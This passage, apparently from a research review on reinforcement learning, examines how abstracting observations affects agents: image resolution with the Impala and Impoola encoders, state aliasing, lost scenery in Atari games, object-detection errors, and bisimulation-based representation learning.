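| Normal → twice as easy | 10.3 → 10.9 | 11.1 → 11.4 |
| Average of all eight tests | 12.0 → 9.1 | 14.5 → 11.1 |

The patch agent scored highest of the six agents in seven of the eight tests, but it also scored higher in training. On average it kept 77% of its training score and the image network kept 76%, so most of its advantage comes from learning the training version better. When the number of enemies rose from about five to nearly 100 and resources became scarce, both agents did very badly.

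The patch agent had a clearer advantage when objects looked unfamiliar. Stanić and colleagues gave trees, cows, enemies and other objects four different looks. When agents trained with only one look and were tested on the other three, the patch agent's score dropped from 11.1 to 8.0 and the image network's from 10.5 to 7.3. When each of the other looks made up 1% of the objects in training, the patch agent's test score rose to 9.3, while the image network's stayed at 7.3.

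Attention alone did not ensure good results. A second object-centric agent learned which parts of the image to group together, and its average test score of 8.9 was slightly below the image network's. In the normal game, this agent scored 10.0 using large patches and 6.9 using single pixels. Stanić and colleagues suspect that the score was lower with single pixels because the agent first had to learn which pixels belong to the same object.

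### What relative positions require

Derstroff and colleagues chose every anchor by hand, using their knowledge of the game, and leave automatic selection to future work. Tag shows how badly a poor choice can hurt performance. The anchor must also exist at every step, and the agent must always be able to locate it.

Their experiments also assume perfect object extraction. A detector that works from images would make mistakes, and relative lists could be especially sensitive to them, because misplacing the anchor shifts every other object's relative position by the same amount, while misplacing any other object makes only one entry wrong.

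The invariance proof also covers three dimensions, but Derstroff and colleagues tested agents only in two-dimensional environments. The anchors in Atari and Foosball have no heading, so those results concern only shifts, and the evidence for rotation comes entirely from Tag.

A graph containing the relative position of every pair of objects would need no anchor and would be equally immune to shifts, but its size grows with the square of the number of objects. The nine objects in Tag would need 72 relative positions, counting each direction separately, instead of nine entries in a list. Derstroff and colleagues argue that their method is simpler, but they did not compare the two.

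## Does a sharper image help or hurt?

Most of the experiments so far change both how an input describes the scene and how much detail it contains. Changing only an image's resolution tests the effect of discarding detail on its own.

Trumpp and colleagues ran this test on Procgen's 16 games, which agents normally receive as 64×64 colour images. They modified the software to draw the scenes at 48, 64, 80, 96 or 112 pixels a side, without changing the field of view, rules or rewards. Coarse images obscure details that could affect an agent's choice, such as which way the player's fish is facing in Bigfish. The agents received one image at a time, not a stack of four, so they could not see movement directly.

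The agents learned with PPO, using one of two encoders, each in three widths (filters per layer), with five runs per game. In the main test, they trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then played 2,500 episodes on levels drawn from the generator's full range. The scores below are interquartile means, scaled so that 0 is meant to represent random play and 1 the best possible play.

### Two encoders, opposite trends

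The encoders have the same convolutional layers and differ in one later step. Impala, the usual encoder for Procgen, passes on every feature at every position in the image. Impoola first averages each feature over the whole image, a step known as global average pooling.

Impala's best score on new levels was 0.527, with 80-pixel images, and it did worse at higher resolutions. Impoola kept improving as resolution increased and reached 0.674 at 112 pixels, the highest resolution in the main test. Both encoders got these scores at their greatest width.

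Impoola's best score is 28% higher than Impala's, but this figure combines the effects of encoder and resolution. Trumpp and colleagues also report that Impoola improved by about 18% on its own score at 64 pixels, but they compare the narrowest network at 64 pixels with the widest at 112, so this figure combines the effects of width and resolution. The 18% gain also implies that the narrowest Impoola scored about 0.57 at 64 pixels, the standard resolution, which was already higher than Impala's best score.

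The gap between training and test scores shows the effect of resolution alone more clearly. For the widest Impoola, the gap shrank from about 0.30 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112. Training scores were around 0.9 and changed little, so sharper images seem to have raised the score on new test levels by roughly 0.07, from about 0.6.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean better generalisation, since an agent that plays at random has almost no gap. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring random play on both training and new levels for comparison. In the game Heist, Keshari's PPO agents scored 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps, no better than random play at 3.15. Longer training widened the gap by raising their score on the training levels to 6.94, while their score on new levels stayed the same.

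Gaps from different studies are also hard to compare because agents can choose actions in different ways. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they picked actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. The same networks scored 0.60, below the 1.17 for random play, when they always took the most probable action. Impoola's result is more convincing than a smaller gap alone would be, because its test scores rose while its training scores held steady.

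In harder versions of the games, both encoders did better at 96 pixels than at 64. The agents trained for 100 million steps and were further from the maximum score on their training levels, so they had more room to improve. Impala can therefore sometimes use extra detail, though the gap between its scores on training and test levels stayed larger than Impoola's.

Trumpp and colleagues also trained agents on an unlimited number of levels. Higher resolution helped less here, but Impoola still gained from it, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on having few training levels. Both encoders performed worse at resolutions below 64 pixels.

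### Where the extra weights go

The convolutional layers halve the image's height and width three times, so a 64×64 image becomes an 8×8 grid and a 112×112 image a 14×14 grid. In the narrowest networks, each grid position has 64 features, also called channels. Impala flattens the grid into one long list and connects every number in it to each of 256 outputs, with a separate weight for each connection. At 64 pixels, this takes

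8 × 8 × 64 × 256 = 1,048,576 weights.

Impoola has only one average per channel to connect, which takes 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights at any resolution.

| Image side | Grid | Weights after flattening | Weights after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6×6 | 589,824 | 16,384 |
| 64 | 8×8 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |
| 80 | 10×10 | 1,638,400 | 16,384 |
| 96 | 12×12 | 2,359,296 | 16,384 |
| 112 | 14×14 | 3,211,264 | 16,384 |

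The rest of the network has about 393,000 adjustable parameters at any resolution, so the flattened layer's share of the total grows from 73% at 64 pixels to 89% at 112.

Each of these weights applies to one position, as in the image networks that failed on shifted Atari scenes. An agent that learns to respond to a bullet in one grid cell may therefore have to relearn the response for other cells, and a sharper image has more cells.

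Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found the problem by accident when a programming mistake removed nearly all the weights in this one layer and the agent still played well. They then added pooling, which improved scores at the standard 64 pixels for both PPO and DQN agents.

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) reached a similar conclusion on Atari. They used Rainbow agents to study why larger networks often play worse. Enlarging only the layer that receives the encoder's output lowered scores about as much as enlarging the whole network by the same number of weights. Average pooling raised scores across 60 Atari games, as well as on Procgen and Atari 100k. Pooling therefore helps beyond PPO and Procgen, but Sokar and Castro didn't vary the resolution.

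### How an agent can act without locations

Pooling averages each channel's values over all grid positions. If a feature has the value 1 in one cell of an 8×8 grid and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1/64 wherever that cell is. The average therefore indicates how much of the feature the image contains, but not where the feature is.

An agent can still aim and dodge because the convolutional layers combine information from different parts of the image before pooling averages the features. Each feature in the final grid can depend on a region up to 141 pixels across, which is larger than any image in the main test. A feature can therefore represent "an enemy just above the player", and averaging preserves this relation. Convolutional networks can also detect the edges of the image, so they keep some information about absolute position.

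Pooling thus favours relative positions over absolute ones, much as an object list does when it gives positions relative to the player. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues tested this in Bigfish by moving all the characters together against a fixed background. The action probabilities changed considerably for agents with Impala but stayed fairly stable for agents with Impoola.

Impala, which uses flattening, had an advantage over Impoola, which uses pooling, early in training in Coinrun and Ninja. The view follows the player in these games, so an object's position on the screen shows where it is relative to the player, and pooling discards this useful information. A compromise that averages each quarter of the image separately matched Impala in these two games and outperformed it in the others, where full pooling did better still. Impala's early lead disappeared in the harder versions, and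 in Ninja a higher resolution helped Impoola overtake Impala.

Impoola has fewer weights than Impala and less information about location, and either difference could explain its better scores. To investigate, Trumpp and colleagues tried several changes to Impala at 64 and 96 pixels.

- **Fewer outputs:** They reduced the layer's outputs from 256 to 50, which removes about 80% of its weights but keeps the grid. Scores fell on training levels and rose on new ones.
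- **A fourth convolutional block:** This halves the grid's sides once more. The deeper network gained clearly from the sharper image and was the best of the modified versions.
- **Larger filters:** These let each feature depend on a wider region but leave the flattened layer as large as before. They hurt at 64 pixels and gave no advantage at 96.

Reducing the number of weights evidently helps even when the network keeps locations. None of these versions matched Impoola, so discarding locations may help too, but the experiments don't show how much.

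### Dormant neurons and narrower attention

A neuron is dormant if its output stays close to zero and so contributes almost nothing to the network's decisions. In the main test, Impala's share of dormant neurons rose steadily with resolution, while Impoola's stayed lower and more stable. Impala's dormant neurons were concentrated in the first convolutional block, where shortcut connections let signals bypass some layers. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the huge flattened layer disturbs the training signals that reach this block.

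The evidence for that explanation is indirect. As resolution rose in the harder games, the share of dormant neurons fell slightly and scores improved. Dormancy and poor scores occur together in both settings, but either could cause the other. Sokar and Castro also found the dormant neurons of their enlarged Rainbow networks mainly in the layers after the encoder, not in its first block.

Trumpp and colleagues then examined which parts of the image affected the agents' actions in Starpilot, a space shooter. They calculated how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would alter the policy's action probabilities, and counted a pixel as ignored if its effect was less than a tenth of the 99th percentile across pixels.

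With Impoola, the ignored share of the image grew from about 72% at 64 pixels to 82% at 112. The remaining pixels clustered around the player, nearby enemies and projectiles. Impala's ignored share hardly changed on new levels. Both encoders received the same images, so sharper outlines alone can't explain Impoola's narrower attention. The part of the network that estimates the value of a situation responded to large areas of the screen at every resolution, which makes sense because that value depends on the whole scene.

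This analysis covers one game, which Trumpp and colleagues chose partly because resolution made a large difference there. It is reasonable evidence that the pooled network used the added detail to pick out objects, but it doesn't show that narrower attention caused the higher scores.

### Which games gained, and at what cost

Increasing the resolution from 64 to 112 pixels helped most in games with small or distant objects. In Dodgeball and Starpilot, the agent has to track small moving objects. In Maze and Heist, sharper images probably help it see distant passages and keys. The increase helped little in Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper, because their main obstacles are already clear at 64 pixels. Agents had trouble learning Plunder, and more pixels didn't solve this.

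This pattern is consistent with state aliasing, since extra detail helps most where the coarse image hides a difference that matters. In the hard version of Starpilot, Impoola kept improving as images grew to 224 pixels a side but did not improve further at 256.

Increasing the image size from 64 to 112 pixels a side roughly tripled the number of pixels and made training take about 2.7 times as long. For networks of middle width, a run went from under two hours to about five on an A100 graphics processor, and memory use rose from about 16 to nearly 30 gigabytes. Pooling did not reduce training time or memory use. At 96 pixels, the flattened layer of the middle-width Impala holds 80% of the network's parameters but accounts for only 0.6% of its multiplications, because the convolutional layers reuse each weight at every position.

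The study compares agents after equal numbers of steps, not equal amounts of computing. In the time it takes to train an agent on 112-pixel images, another could train for 2.7 times as many steps on 64-pixel images. The extra steps might not help much in the main test, where agents had nearly mastered their training levels, but they could make up some of the difference in the harder games.

### Abstracting after seeing the detail

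Impoola did best with the most detailed images, but it also discards more detail than Impala. At 112 pixels, its narrowest version averages the 12,544 numbers in the final grid down to 64. The results are therefore evidence against discarding detail before the image reaches the network, but not against abstraction in general.

Shrinking an image can blur a tiny bullet into the background, even when the player's survival depends on it. Impoola averages only after 15 convolutional layers, which are trained on the task and can turn the bullet into a signal strong enough to remain after averaging. The designer still chooses to discard location, but the agent learns which features to average.

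Impala, the standard encoder, did best at 80 pixels, so the standard low resolution suits it fairly well. A researcher who tested sharper images only with Impala might conclude that they hurt performance. Whether discarding detail helps can therefore depend on the network, as it did for the two kinds of object list in the last section.

### Other tests of resolution

*Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Querido, Sardinha and Melo, 2023), an earlier comparison on Atari, found no clear effect from using sharper images. It trained PPO agents on the usual 84×84 images and on full 210×160 frames, using DQN's image network. Some agents received a stack of four frames, while others received one frame at a time and had a memory. The table shows the average of three runs and, for Space Invaders, the standard deviation.

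| Game and agent | 84×84 | 210×160 |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, frame stack | 20.98 | 20.83 |
| Pong, memory | 20.00 | 19.85 |
| Space Invaders, frame stack | 2,013 ± 245 | 2,222 ± 201 |
| Space Invaders, memory | 1,078 ± 246 | 813 ± 112 |

Agents had no room to improve in Pong. In Space Invaders, one kind of agent did better with the sharper image and the other did worse, but with only three runs, neither difference is reliable. DQN's image network flattens its features, as Impala does, so the lack of a clear gain is consistent with the Procgen results.

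In simulated keyhole surgery, the value of sharper images depended on the task. Scheikl and colleagues (*LapGym*, 2023) trained PPO agents to pull on tissue until a marked point reached a target. When the point had to come within 2 millimetres, agents succeeded 40% of the time with 64×64 images and 100% with 128×128 images. With a tolerance of 5 millimetres, agents ended up equally successful at either image size, but those with sharper images learned faster. The advantage appeared only when the marked point varied between attempts, because otherwise the agent could learn one movement and ignore the point.

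In another of Scheikl and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to guide an instrument to a sphere. Sharper images brought no significant improvement and slowed learning. They suggest that the network's filters were the wrong size to detect the tiny changes in the sphere's apparent size that indicate depth.

An older study had already shown that an agent's network can fail to use detail in its images. In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) gave an agent eye tests, including one in which it had to identify which way a broken ring was facing. A person who viewed the same 84×84 images could recognise smaller rings than the agent could. The agent also learned to point at large targets faster than at small ones. When a large object worth 1 point appeared beside a small one worth 2, it tended to choose the large one.

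This suggested a way to make important objects larger without adding pixels. Leibo and colleagues rendered scenes from a laser-tag game at 168×168, then reduced them to 84×84 by dropping more rows and columns towards the edges than near the centre. The centre, where players usually keep their target, stayed sharp. Scores rose on all eight laser-tag tasks with the same network and number of pixels, so the location of the lost detail can matter as much as the amount.

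*StarWM* (2026) shrank the object instead of the image, training agents to control simulated walking and running bodies shown at half their usual height and width. All the methods tested did worse, including one that internally divides the image into an 8×8 grid. A coarse grid inside the network can therefore limit performance even if the image is sharp enough.

Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations provide less direct evidence, because they don't learn by trial and error. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), policies did equally well with images of 224, 512 and 768 pixels a side, all at or above the size where Starpilot stopped improving. But in *RynnVLA-001* (2025), performance fell substantially when the images shrank from 384 to 256 pixels, apparently because a separate component that compresses the images became less accurate.

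Keeping only part of the image sharp has also given mixed results for robots. The system in *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) concentrates detail around the point where a person would look. This cut the computation for vision by 94% with no loss of performance. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), blurring everything except the area around that point lowered the success rate from 85.9% to 78.5%. The blur may have hidden useful context such as the edges of the table.

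### What one benchmark and one algorithm leave open

The evidence that sharper images improve generalisation comes mainly from one algorithm, PPO, on one set of two-dimensional games, Procgen. Trumpp and colleagues say that three-dimensional scenes, continuous control and algorithms that reuse old experience still need testing. Atari agents might gain less, because they see movement across several stacked frames, while a Procgen agent has to infer it from details such as which way a ship is pointing.

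The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, might also explain part of Impala's decline. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues chose the rate using 64-pixel images. The later study adjusted it for width but not for resolution, although Impala's largest layer triples in size between 64 and 112 pixels.

The test levels also contained new layouts but no new kinds of object or rule. The advantage of object masks was clearest when the colours changed after training. None of these studies tests whether an agent trained on sharper images copes better or worse with such a change. Extra detail could make objects easier to recognise but also give the agent more shortcuts to learn.

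## When does abstraction remove something the policy needs?

Sharper images raised scores most in games where coarse images had blurred small, important objects. Other losses of detail are harder to notice because an agent can often compensate for them during training. It may infer the missing detail from earlier observations or, if the detail never changes in the training game, learn it from experience. The loss then shows only when the game, the goal or the quality of the object detection changes.

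### One observation, two situations

The simplest kind of loss is state aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards and should back up if there is a battery charger behind it. Its view is the same with or without the charger, so no policy that uses only the current view can be right in both cases.

A single frame of Pong doesn't show the ball's direction either, but a stack of frames does. If the ball is in column 40 in one frame and column 44 in the next, it is moving right at four columns per step. Two frames are enough to show velocity, and a third shows whether the velocity is changing. Blüml and colleagues gave their image agents the last four inputs and their object-list agents the last two.

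A stack of the last few observations helps only if they contain the missing fact. A robot that passed the charger 50 steps ago needs a longer memory, such as a recurrent network. This kind of network carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next and can learn to store useful facts in them.

Without such help, aliasing can prevent an agent from learning even when the same action is best in both of the situations it confuses. Whitehead and Ballard show this in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) with a row of eight states. The agent can move left or right, and it earns 5,000 points for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. The discount factor is 0.8, so each extra step from the goal reduces a state's value by a fifth. The agent cannot tell state 2 from state 5.

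The last column of the table gives the values Q-learning would estimate if the agent always started at the left end and moved right, passing through both states once per attempt.

| State | Steps to goal | True value | Estimate with 2 and 5 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| 4 | 3 | 3,200 | 2,151 |
| 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| 6 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In state 3, the agent should move right to state 4. But moving left leads to the merged state, which has a higher estimate (2,688 against 2,151), so an agent that is free to change its policy turns back. Moving left always takes it to state 2, never to state 5. Because it now rarely reaches state 5, the estimate for the merged state falls until moving right looks better again. The agent then reaches state 5 more often, the estimate rises, and the cycle repeats. Whitehead and Ballard found that the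 agent never stopped switching between policies.

The merged problem is no longer Markov, because moving right from the merged state leads to state 3 or state 6 depending on where the agent was earlier. Q-learning assumes that only the current state matters, so it averages the two outcomes even though they come from different original states.

Whitehead and Ballard's solution was to let the agent take several views of the same scene. Their agent stacks coloured blocks and receives the features of only two objects at a time, but it can choose which two. After each move, it compares views and relies on the one with the highest estimated value. If that estimate proves too high, the algorithm resets it to zero, so the agent gradually stops relying on misleading views. The method requires a deterministic world in which at least one available view contains everything the agent needs. It cannot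 help an agent whose designer has fixed its mask in advance, because that agent has only one view.

### Learning a model from merged states

Merging causes a related problem for agents that learn a model of their environment by counting what happens after each action. The usual guarantees for these methods assume that the outcomes they count are independent. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that merging can break this assumption.

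In one example, states 1 and 2 look identical to the agent and form group A. From state 1, the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2, it moves to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always leads to state 1, and C always leads to state 2.

Suppose the agent starts in state 1. The first time it leaves A, it reaches B with probability 0.6. The second time, the overall probability is

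0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The agent reaches B both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because reaching B the first time returns it to state 1, where B is more likely. If the two outcomes were independent, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312.

Starre and colleagues prove that counting still works if the merged states have similar rewards and similar chances of reaching each group. The dependence between outcomes is weak enough for another inequality to apply, although its bound requires about four times as many samples for the same accuracy. How much experience the agent needs depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states. But the guaranteed return falls by a penalty that grows with the square of the number of steps considered, so this guarantee, like the earlier bounds on merging, can be very loose.

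### Scenery that never changes

Abstraction can also remove scenery that looks unimportant. The masks used by Blüml and colleagues hide the maze in Ms. Pac-Man and the river in Riverraid, where the player's jet crashes if it touches the banks. Their white boxes also hide which way the player is facing in Skiing. The missing details didn't seem to matter in the original games, where agents with masks scored about as well as agents with grey images, or better.

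The river's shape did matter when Blüml and colleagues tested the trained agents on a modified version of Riverraid with a straight river of constant width.

| Input | Original river | Straight river | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 7,849 | 6,689 | −15% |
| Appearance kept | 7,939 | 2,904 | −63% |
| White boxes | 8,077 | 2,705 | −67% |
| Class shades | 8,160 | 2,833 | −65% |
| Object channels | 7,954 | 2,932 | −63% |
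| Object list | 3,934 | 3,063 | −22% |

The original river follows the same course in every game, so agents with masks could learn where the banks were without seeing them. For example, an agent might learn to keep left when a particular group of ships appears. This worked as well as seeing the banks, so the agents' normal scores did not show that information was missing. On the straight river, what the agents had learned about the course was wrong, and nothing in their input could correct it.

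The straight river does not seem harder in itself. DQN agents with ordinary images scored 13,066 on it, up from 8,987 on the original river. With sticky actions, the PPO agent with grey images scored 8,104, slightly more than on the original, while the agents with masks or channels stayed below 3,000. This is good evidence that hiding the river removed something useful, although Blüml and colleagues didn't train agents on rivers that vary. Such training might have taught the agents with masks to infer the banks from the positions of ships and other objects.

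Changing the maze in Ms. Pac-Man gave a less informative result. All agents trained only on the first maze, and with every type of input they lost at least 82% of their score in each of the three later mazes. Agents with grey images scored between 101 and 561 there, and agents with the three kinds of mask scored between 254 and 664. The grey images showed the new walls, but the walls had never changed in training, so the agents had no reason to learn to use them. An agent therefore needs both the detail in its input and training in which that detail varies and affects what it should do.

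The skier's direction is a different case because the agent can recover it from the stack of inputs. If the skier's box moves left from one input to the next, the skier is heading left. Blüml and colleagues found scores between −3,201 and −3,264 with the grey image, the three masks and the object channels, although *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) had argued that agents need the direction to play Skiing.

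However, training used a modified reward because the game's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. At every step, the modified reward subtracted half a point for each unit of difference between the skier's direction and a fixed value. The agents with white boxes never received the direction as input, but their training reward depended on it. The result shows that an agent can ski without observing its direction after training with such a reward. It is weak evidence that the agent could have learned to do so from the original reward.

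### A change of goal

An abstraction can contain everything the agent needs for one task but too little for the next. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot in a room with two doors, A and B, and a clock. If the robot earns a reward only for opening door A, a bisimulation can drop door B and the clock, since neither affects the reward. But if the designer later rewards the robot for opening door B, its input will lack the door it has to open.

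Wang and colleagues instead decide what to keep by asking how each variable relates to the robot's actions.

- **Controllable variables** are those the robot can change, such as the two doors.
- **Action-relevant variables** are those it cannot change but that alter the effects of its actions, such as an obstacle that might block door A.
- **Action-irrelevant variables** are all the others, such as the clock.

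Their abstraction drops only the action-irrelevant variables. To identify these variables, they train a network to predict each variable's next value, both from the complete state and with one variable missing. If leaving out the clock, for example, makes the predictions worse by more than a set threshold, at least one variable's next value depends on the clock.

This abstraction transfers to more tasks because a door responds to a push in the same way in every task, even though the rewards differ. Most tasks also require a robot to change something, and the abstraction keeps everything the robot can change. It fails when the reward depends on an action-irrelevant variable, such as the time of day if the robot earns a point for opening door A only at 1 pm. Wang and colleagues accept this limit because an abstraction that worked for every possible reward would have to keep every detail.

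Such tasks may be more common than they assumed. A follow-up paper, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a traffic light. A self-driving car cannot change the light, and the light doesn't alter how the car responds to its controls. The earlier method would therefore drop the light, and the car could not obey it. The newer method learns once how the variables affect each other, then learns for each task which of them affect the reward. It keeps those variables and any that influence them, so the abstraction changes with the task.

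The researchers tested the new method on five simulated control tasks, adding 40 irrelevant variables to each. Agents that received the ideal abstraction from the start learned fastest in all five. In the hardest task, a robot arm had to use an L-shaped tool to pull a block within reach, then pick up the block and put it in a box. Even after 40,000 attempts, agents with the complete state learned only to grasp the tool, but agents with the new method got much further.

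In two block-moving tasks, the researchers also gave the irrelevant variables unfamiliar random values. Agents with the ideal abstraction or the new method performed about as well as before, but agents that kept everything they could control did worse because that included blocks the task did not involve.

A narrow abstraction helps an agent learn its present task quickly and ignore unrelated changes, but a broader one leaves it better prepared for other tasks. The size of the benefit in these experiments depends partly on the 40 distractors the researchers added. Both methods start from a list of separate variables, so neither can yet choose what to discard from an image.

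### Errors in object detection

A detector that works from images makes more mistakes than software that reads the console's memory. If the detector misses the ball in Pong, the policy receives the same input as when there is no ball, so it cannot use that input to identify the mistake.

Small errors may do little harm if they also occur in training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* reports a test in which each object had a 5% chance of going undetected and positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. In every game except Kangaroo, agents given object lists learned policies comparable to those they learned without these errors.

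A short memory easily compensates for a detector's isolated misses. If each miss is independent and has a probability of 5%, an object will be missing from all four inputs in only one of every 160,000 stacks. But if the detector loses an object for 20 steps in a row, the stack will end up with no trace of it.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports this difference in a policy that steers an aircraft towards a flying target. The policy relies on a Kalman filter, which estimates the target's position from past detections and the target's predicted movement. In training, the filter easily compensated for scattered missed detections, but clustered ones made its estimates less reliable, and the policy learned to fly more cautiously. In a real flight, the aircraft still intercepted its target after at least 1.7 seconds without a detection. Training did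 not include false detections, such as birds or clouds mistaken for the target.

An earlier image can also make up for missing detections. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's policy by imitation. The policy received the current camera image, a copy with a box drawn around the object to handle, and, throughout the attempt, the first image with its box. When a later box is missing, the camera image still shows every object, but not which of several similar ones to pick up. The first image shows which one, so the policy can continue instead of stalling. Wu and colleagues report that this keeps the policy robust to missed detections and inaccurate boxes, though they also removed and mislabelled boxes at random during training, which may have contributed. An old image would probably help less with a moving target.

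Memory helps less when a label is wrong than when information is missing, because the error is not obvious to the agent. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) simulates agents that look for food among predators and sometimes receive the wrong label. Agents that acted directly on the labels often approached predators. Agents that checked a label before acting made this mistake least often, but more of them starved as the labels became less reliable, because checking used time and energy.

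Errors in position can also lower scores. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) tested two older vision-language models, which choose moves from images and text without training on the game. GPT-4o's score in Breakout fell from 86 to 43 when the object coordinates contained random errors of roughly 16 to 20 pixels. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores ranged from 53 to 88 across the noise levels. The two results do not conflict with those in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks*, because the 16-to-20-pixel errors were at least five times as large as the errors in that paper and the models could not adapt to them through training.

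### How to test for lost information

The most direct way to test whether a policy needs discarded features is to restore them one at a time and retrain. In Riverraid, a designer could add an object channel that marks the riverbanks, then train several new agents with it and several without. Retraining is necessary because a network trained without the channel has not learned to use it. Blanking a feature in a trained agent, as Davidson and Lake did in Frostbite, measures how much that agent relies on the feature, but not whether a new agent could learn to do without it. Restoring features one at a time can miss details that matter only in combination. For example, the position of the banks is of little use without the position of the jet.

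A designer with many candidate features can first examine what an agent with full-detail input responds to. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each pixel influences the network's output, sum these estimates for each object, and track the totals during training. They warn that the totals alone cannot show that the policy uses an object, so they also test its behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. The totals are therefore better for choosing which features to restore first than for deciding which to discard.

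Testing agents in environments where the discarded feature varies can reveal losses that don't show up in normal scores. If only the agents with the simplified input do much worse, as on the straight river, the abstraction has probably removed something useful. If agents with the full image also do badly, as in the later mazes of Ms. Pac-Man, the test is inconclusive, and the designer has to train both kinds of agent on several mazes and compare them on new ones.

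The prediction test of Wang, Xiao and colleagues also needs data in which the feature varies. In the original Riverraid, the objects on the screen may already indicate where the river will bend, so removing the banks might hardly affect the predictions.

A designer can also compare the agent with one that receives the complete state. If the agent with the complete state scores clearly higher after long training, the simplified input probably lacks something. If it doesn't, the simplified input may still lack something, because a complete state can be harder to learn from, as it was in the task with the L-shaped tool. A fairer comparison adds the complete state to the simplified input, so that both agents receive the same structure. The environments should also vary, because an agent that has memorised a fixed river may gain nothing from seeing it.

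## Can an agent learn what to ignore from full-detail input?

A designer who simplifies an input has to guess what the policy will need. The alternative is to give the agent the full input and train its encoder to discard what doesn't matter. The discarded detail is still in the input, so the encoder can learn to use it with further training.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce an encoder that ignores irrelevant detail. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on images of a simple platform game, then tested them on versions that looked different but had the same rules and rewards. Across 34 comparisons, changing the player character's appearance did relatively little harm, but changing the background or lighting often made the success rate collapse. In some cases the agents still ran forwards but no longer completed the task.

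If the background never changes in training, an agent whose encoder responds to it can earn as much reward as one whose encoder ignores it. Researchers have therefore tried adding training signals, changing the network, varying the images and training the encoder in advance.

### Learning distances between situations

Bisimulation, which merges states only if they have the same rewards and lead to the same groups, gives a yes-or-no answer. Neural networks learn more easily from a graded one, so researchers turn bisimulation into a distance. The best-known example is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and four colleagues presented in 2021. It trains towards the distance

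d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γW(P₁, P₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards that the current policy earns in the two states, and P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions over the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P₁ into P₂. W uses d to measure how far apart the next states are, so d also depends on all later steps.

The encoder φ turns each observation into a set of features. Training adjusts it to minimise

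(‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖ − d(s₁, s₂))²

over pairs of observations, using estimates of the rewards and next states. The features of two observations should end up as far apart as their consequences.

Suppose two images show a walking robot in the same pose in front of different videos. If the policy ignores the videos, the rewards and the next poses match, so the distance is 0 and training pushes the images' features together. If the poses differ, and the only effect is that one leads to an extra point of reward ten steps later, the distance with a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

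The distance depends on the policy, which can cause problems early in training. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that the distance is guaranteed to filter out irrelevant noise if the policy already ignores that noise. A half-trained policy might step left whenever the background is red. Two images of the same pose against different backgrounds would then lead to different rewards, and the encoder would learn to keep the background colour. An older version of the distance avoids this problem by comparing the states under every action, but it takes a lot of computation.

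*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by a different group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the distance can also merge states that need different actions. In the paper's example, the policy chooses at random between two actions in each of two states. One action earns 0 and the other earns 1, but the action that earns 1 differs between the states. The average reward is ½ in both states, so the distance between them is 0.

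The revised distance compares the rewards for each pair of actions before averaging. The four differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward gap becomes ½. The revision also lets the balance between rewards and next states change during training. Adding the revised distance to two existing methods improved their performance on simulated control tasks, with three runs per task.

However, the revised distance may no longer treat two images as identical when they show the same state against different backgrounds. If the policy happens to choose different actions in each, the same calculation gives them a reward gap of ½. Luo and colleagues point out this problem in MICo, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues revised.

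### How much do the distances contribute?

Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn such distances, including DBC and MICo, across 370 combinations of DMControl tasks and distractions. The agents received either images or lists of numbers. The distractions included random noise, still pictures and videos in the background.

The experiments included two simpler agents for comparison. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard method for continuous control and had no extra training signal. DeepMDP adds two prediction tasks to SAC. From its current features and the action, the network predicts the reward and its own features at the next step. Bisimulation preserves the same two things, but DeepMDP never computes a distance between states. Random flicker is hard to predict, so the second task discourages the encoder from keeping it, though a predictable distraction, such as a clock, would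 be easier to keep.

Both simpler agents were strong competitors, but the distance-based methods RAP and SimSR did best, RAP on images and SimSR on lists of numbers. Much of SimSR's success came from predicting its own next features and rescaling its features to a fixed length. When Luo and colleagues trained the encoder on the distance loss alone, the loss did little to help it filter out noise.

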